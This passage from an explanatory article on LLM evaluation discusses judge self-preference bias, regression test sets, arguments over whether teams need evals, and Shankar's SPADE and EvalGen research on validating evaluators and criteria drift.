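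On coding problems, most judges were more lenient with their own work. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 1 for the largest Qwen model. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria together, which is a small drawback of having one judge per failure mode.

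Self-preference also appears when judges rank answers, though ranking is less like what the course teaches. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, and each placed its own higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to separate self-preference bias from differences in quality. This objection doesn't apply to the coding results of Pombal and colleagues, who counted only answers that had failed.

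Husain's advice still holds for a team that tests one product with one model. The labelled examples come from that product, so any leniency the judge shows towards its output already lowers the measured TPR. Leniency becomes a problem when the team uses the judge to choose between models. Suppose models A and B each fail 20% of the time, and a judge built on A catches 60% of A's failures and 80% of B's, with a TNR of 95% for both. The judge will flag 16% of A's outputs and 20% of B's, so A will look better.

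A team in this position should have an expert label outputs from both models and check the judge against those labels separately for each model. A smaller model from the same family isn't a safe substitute, because both papers found that judges also favour models from their own family. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and this approach requires paying for five judges.

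### Before and after a release

The team collects its important cases in a regression set, which it runs before each release to see whether a change has brought back an old failure. Husain says these sets often grow to 100 or more examples, covering the main features, past bugs and known edge cases. He prefers code-based checks to judges for these sets because the team runs them so often.

Each example should be as simple as the failure allows. If a shopping assistant gives the wrong return period in the fourth turn of a conversation, the team first asks about the return period in a single message. If the assistant still gets it wrong, the test doesn't need the other turns. If the failure depends on the earlier turns, the team can replay the real messages up to that point and test the next reply.

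After the release, the team runs its evaluators on a sample of live traces. It usually has no reference answers for these, so it relies more on judges. When the team finds another failure mode through monitoring or a new round of error analysis, it adds examples of it to the regression set.

The team also removes tests or runs them less often. A test that every example passes gives the team no new information, and Husain would first try to make it harder. Whether the team then keeps the test and how often it runs depend on its cost and on how bad the failure would be. In his examples, a team retires an expensive judge of general answer quality or runs it every two weeks, but runs a cheap check for saved contacts on every change. Before every release, the team runs a judge that checks whether a legal assistant leaks confidential information, even if that judge has never failed an example.

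A test that always passes may also be broken. Steve suggests taking a failure the team has already fixed, putting it back in a separate copy of the code, and running the tests. If the score doesn't change, the test can't detect the problem it was meant to catch. It would be sensible to try this before retiring any test.

As the set changes, old and new scores stop being comparable. A pass rate that falls from 90% to 75% may only mean the team added harder examples. Husain suggests also following longer trends with product measures, such as how many customers leave.

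### Writing tests before features

Some developers practise "eval-driven development", writing tests before they build a feature. Husain and Shankar generally advise against it, because the team would have to guess which failures to test for. They make an exception for specific constraints with a clear definition of success, such as never mentioning competitors.

Husain's advice allows a team to write tests for severe failures before any customer has had the problem, but he asks the team to attack its own product first and trigger the failure at least once. The team building the legal assistant could pose as one client, try to extract another client's secrets, and turn a successful attempt into a test.

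### Whether teams need evals at all

During 2025, some developers argued online that good products didn't need evals, often citing Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *evals are a scam and were being gaslit*, an undated post on Substack, accuses vendors of selling complexity and dismisses ready-made scores for relevancy, toxicity and correctness. It tells developers to find the metrics that matter for their own product. Husain and Shankar give the same advice and also consider ready-made scores misleading measures of quality. The post also lists courses and e-books among the vendors' marketing methods.

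Claude Code's history is weak evidence against using evals. According to Anthropic, the team began with fast changes based on feedback from staff and outside users, and later added evals for narrow areas such as concision and file edits. Anthropic says that working without evals starts to fail once an agent has many users. When users report that the agent feels worse after a change, developers can only guess whether it is. Claude Code's history does support waiting until a product has users before building many tests, which is also a reason to be wary of eval-driven development.

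Shankar replied to critics in *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, an essay on her website. She argued that teams that say they don't use evals often do error analysis informally, by using their own product constantly and fixing what goes wrong. Coding products also benefit from model makers' extensive testing on programming tasks. Steve adds that programmers use coding agents all day and can often verify code with little effort, while doctors won't test a clinical tool between patients.

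Steve complains about teams that have evals and ignore them. He describes dashboards where a score rises from 0.71 to 0.74 and nobody knows what either number means. He asks teams to name the last decision an eval changed, such as a delayed release or a rejected model. This standard is harder to meet than having a validated judge, because a team can measure a failure accurately and still release the product on schedule.

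A more practical objection is that evals can be expensive and slow. *we need better evals for llm applications*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that development costs on many projects were fairly negligible until evals began. Running 1,000 examples could take tens of minutes or even hours, which slowed experiments. Small regression sets and code-based checks make evals cheaper and faster to run, but they don't reduce the time an expert spends on labels.

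Husain and Shankar's figure of 60–80% of development time includes error analysis, and they expect most of the effort to go into understanding failures, much of which a team would otherwise call debugging. The figure therefore supports the objection less than it seems to. It also dates back to at least July 3, 2025, when Willison quoted it, and it hasn't changed now that agents help with the reading. For a team that is just starting, the FAQ suggests spending 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

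## Shankar's research on validating evaluators

The course draws on two systems that Shankar and her colleagues built in 2024, SPADE and EvalGen. Both generate checks for a developer and use human labels to select which to keep. While watching people use EvalGen, the researchers also identified criteria drift, in which grading outputs changes people's standards for a good output.

### Checks from a prompt's history

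A developer who sees a bad output often adds an instruction to the prompt. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li et al., 2024) treats these edits as a record of what the developer wants. In its example, a prompt asks a model to explain why a user should watch a certain film. Over seven versions, the developer adds instructions that each suggest a check on the output: the note must be concise, stay within 100 words, and not mention the user's race or other sensitive attributes.

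SPADE sends each prompt edit to GPT-4, which describes possible checks in plain words and then writes them as short programs. Some of these programs send a language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the note is concise. SPADE uses every edit, not just the final prompt, partly because developers delete instructions to save money but still expect the same behaviour.

This produces far too many checks. A prompt for suggesting outfits went through 16 versions, which yielded 106 checks. Even fairly accurate checks can reject many good outputs when used together, because an output fails if it fails any one of them. For the outfit prompt, 67 of the checks each wrongly failed at most 25% of the good outputs, but together they failed 88%.

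SPADE therefore looks for a small set of checks that catches enough of the bad outputs without failing too many good ones. The smallest set can be too small, because a few dozen examples won't include every kind of failure. For a prompt that wrote welcome emails, one check caught all 55 bad examples. A second version of SPADE also tries to keep any check that could catch a failure the others would miss, and uses GPT-4 to identify which checks overlap.

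Shankar and colleagues tried this second version on nine prompts from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building on language models. They compared it with keeping every check that was accurate enough by itself. On average, SPADE kept 42% of the candidate checks instead of 56%, and it wrongly failed 10% of good outputs instead of 32%. It also caught fewer bad outputs, 93% instead of almost 100%. The paper's abstract gives the first two reductions as 14% and 21%, but these are percentage points, and false failures fell by about two-thirds.

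These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers measured SPADE's checks on the same labelled examples that SPADE had used to choose them, a mistake that the course's separate test set prevents. ChatGPT also wrote the inputs for six of the nine prompts.

AI Engineer says SPADE has been deployed across more than 2,000 pipelines. Shankar and colleagues, however, describe over 2,000 runs of a public web app that wrote checks but didn't select among them. Users clicked the download button in 48 of those runs, though they could also copy the code. Some of the checks were poor. When told to check an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, for example, GPT-4 wrote programs that searched the response for phrases like "unrelated".

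### EvalGen

SPADE relies heavily on failures that a developer has already noticed and tried to fix. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen to involve the developer earlier:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria for a good output.
2. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria, and chooses code or a language model to check each one.
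3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion.
4. While waiting, the user grades outputs as good or bad.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades.

Users can also grade at least five outputs before they see any criteria. EvalGen alternates between showing them outputs that its checks flag as likely bad and ones that look fine, because random samples of 16 gave very uneven results.

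At the end, EvalGen reports how well the whole set of checks matches the grades. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. In the course's terms, coverage is the TPR of the whole set and the FFR is 1 − TNR. EvalGen combines the two into an alignment score:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

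A set that fails every output has 100% coverage but zero alignment, because its FFR is also 100%. A set that passes every output also has zero alignment.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks. In the medical task, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted details such as symptoms and medication from 84 records of doctor–patient conversations, without identifying the patient. In the product task, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews.

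| | Medical: SPADE | Medical: EvalGen | Product: SPADE | Product: EvalGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded outputs used | 84 | 16 | 100 | 16 |
| Checks kept | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 49% | 73% |
| FFR | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 54% | 66% |

EvalGen's score on the product task is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or about 66%. It caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, compared with SPADE's 24, using far fewer grades and less than half as many checks. But both systems wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. The researchers wanted an FFR of at most 10%, but SPADE couldn't find a workable set of checks at that limit, so they raised it to 40% for both systems.

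The medical result is worse than it looks from the alignment score. Both systems passed 18 of the 27 bad outputs, and including personal information was a common fault on that task. A hospital could hardly rely on either set of checks to protect patients' privacy.

Two of the researchers graded all the outputs, and the team chose EvalGen's criteria. The researchers probably had a much clearer idea of what counted as bad than a new user would. EvalGen and SPADE also select checks differently, so human help with the criteria may not explain the whole improvement on the product task. GPT-4 wrote the checks for both systems. Current models would probably write better ones, so these rates are a poor guide to what a team could achieve today.

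### How people's standards changed

For the user study, Shankar and colleagues recruited nine practitioners who had built products or internal systems on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to create checks for a prompt that extracted up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described them. They could look at 100 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Seven participants started with criteria, and two graded some outputs first.

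Afterwards, the participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings ran from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Some ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria while they graded.

Two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. Some of their earlier grades no longer matched the criterion, even though its name hadn't changed.

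Five participants reinterpreted criteria in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Adding a criterion is easier to handle because the verdicts on the other criteria still stand, although someone has to reread the outputs for the new fault. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output just to be consistent with earlier grades. A judge that learned from those grades would apply a standard the participant no longer held.

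Participants sometimes meant different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers, but for a tweet containing #Nike, one didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades. More grading wouldn't have helped the first person, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading of the criterion.

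Standards can change without improving. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to what GPT-3.5 produced. To tell which, they would have needed to know how the extracted names would be used, but the task had no real customer.

### Reading outputs before writing a rubric

The study supports the course's advice to read outputs before settling on a rubric. Both participants who graded outputs first found it useful, and one discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

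But Shankar and colleagues didn't compare products built with and without error analysis, so the study can't show that the practice leads to better products. It also doesn't establish whether a team should read 20 traces or 100. The participants were also working on a stranger's task and had little reason to hold firm views about proper nouns. An apartment manager, by contrast, knows before reading any traces that an assistant shouldn't offer tours that don't exist. Criteria drift may be weaker in such cases.

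Eight of the nine participants were also pleased with the criteria GPT-4 suggested. The study doesn't settle whether the course is right to withhold suggestions for the first 30 traces, because people can like a suggestion and still overlook what it leaves out.

Shankar has continued to work on criteria that come from the prompt alone. In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,087 prompts that developers had shared through LangChain and produced 12,623 criteria for them. They then trained two small open models, versions of Mistral and Llama 3, to write similar criteria. Both small models scored about 0.82 out of 1 for similarity to the reference criteria, while GPT-4o scored 0.68. The small models took about three seconds per prompt on average, and GPT-4o took nearly nine.

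GPT-4o had also written the reference criteria, but in three passes, which let it add missing criteria and remove bad ones. In the comparison it got only one pass. The small models had therefore learned to imitate GPT-4o's more careful work, which makes them useful for quick first drafts. Nobody graded outputs against the criteria, so the scores don't show whether the criteria would catch real failures. Vir and colleagues acknowledge that a model's criteria may miss some of what developers intend.

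Some of Shankar's other recent work involves people more directly in examining outputs. DocWrangler looks at how people refine a document analysis by inspecting intermediate results and rewriting their instructions. Her research on interactive debugging for retrieval-augmented generation won a Best Paper award at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. For a May 2026 blog post, *Exploring Agent-Assisted Qualitative Analysis*, she tried simple agent set-ups with different amounts of human involvement, but wrote that one post couldn't establish the right way to use agents for this work.

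### Whether standards ever settle

Shankar and colleagues doubted that participants in the EvalGen study would have settled on their criteria if they had graded for another hour or two. They argued that people's criteria depend on the outputs they have seen, so a new prompt or model gives them new reasons to revise. They compared this to a court of law, where new cases keep testing the existing standards. The argument is plausible, but a single 40-minute session can't show what happens over months.

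If they are right, a fixed test set of human labels will go out of date. Suppose an expert has labelled 50 outputs as failures because not all of their entities are proper nouns, and 20 of them would pass under the relaxed rule. A judge that still follows the old rule will get a TPR of 100%, while one that applies the new rule perfectly will flag only 30 of the 50 and get 60%, so the team may try to fix a judge that is working correctly.

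The team can avoid this by relabelling the affected examples whenever a criterion changes. That takes more of the expert's time, but if the team saves the criterion's wording with each label, it can tell which labels to redo.

Experts can also change their verdicts when the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each researcher saw one human-written idea in both rounds without knowing it would return. On a scale from 0 to 10, the second rating was 0.44 points higher on average, but this could have been chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01).

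Individual researchers' ratings were much less steady than the average. Their test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement between the rounds. A person's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points for Zhang and colleagues to be confident that the change wasn't just noise. Despite the paper's title, this is stronger evidence of experts being inconsistent than of their standards drifting in one direction.

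The researchers gave roughly the same weight to qualities such as originality and clarity in both rounds. This doesn't contradict the EvalGen study, because the survey limited them to eight fixed criteria.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The AI-written ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. After they subtracted the rise in the repeated idea's score, the difference was −0.16, but the confidence interval ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so the evaluator might still have helped a little.

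A product team could apply the same idea to its own labelling by mixing some old traces into each new batch and checking whether the expert still gives them the same verdicts. If the verdicts have changed, some of the difference in scores may come from the expert rather than the product.

Two other papers describe how people's judgments shift during grading. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores. When they disagreed with the judge, they tried to clarify the criteria and adjust the rating scales. This resembles criteria drift in a real project, although the judge's scores may have influenced the experts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on surface features such as an answer's length and number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few general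 impressions. They sometimes gave the same score for different reasons, which a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa would not reveal.

### Faults in the judge and the test

Judges are inconsistent too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found no model that was acceptably consistent on every criterion it tested. More detailed instructions tended to make a judge's scores more stable across versions of the prompt. So once a team knows what its expert means by a good output, it should put those details in the judge's prompt.

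Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges can agree while sharing a bias, such as a preference for fluent answers over accurate ones. It recommends comparing the judges' verdicts with people's or with the actual result of the task.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) began as a study of a failure in which a model notices an important part of a problem and later drops or misapplies it. A judge looked for this failure in the work of twelve models in eleven languages, and it seemed to be the most common failure everywhere. When the researchers investigated why the judge's verdicts differed from people's, they found that two translations had lost an essential clause. The models had solved the problem they were given, but its answer no longer matched the reference answer,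 and the judge had counted the mismatch as a reasoning failure.

Researchers have also started to ask for a record of how a judge's criteria change. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on LLM judges, covers whether anyone changed the criteria after tuning the judge and how they decided to stop. With such a record, a team could tell whether a score rose because the judge improved or because the criteria became easier to meet.
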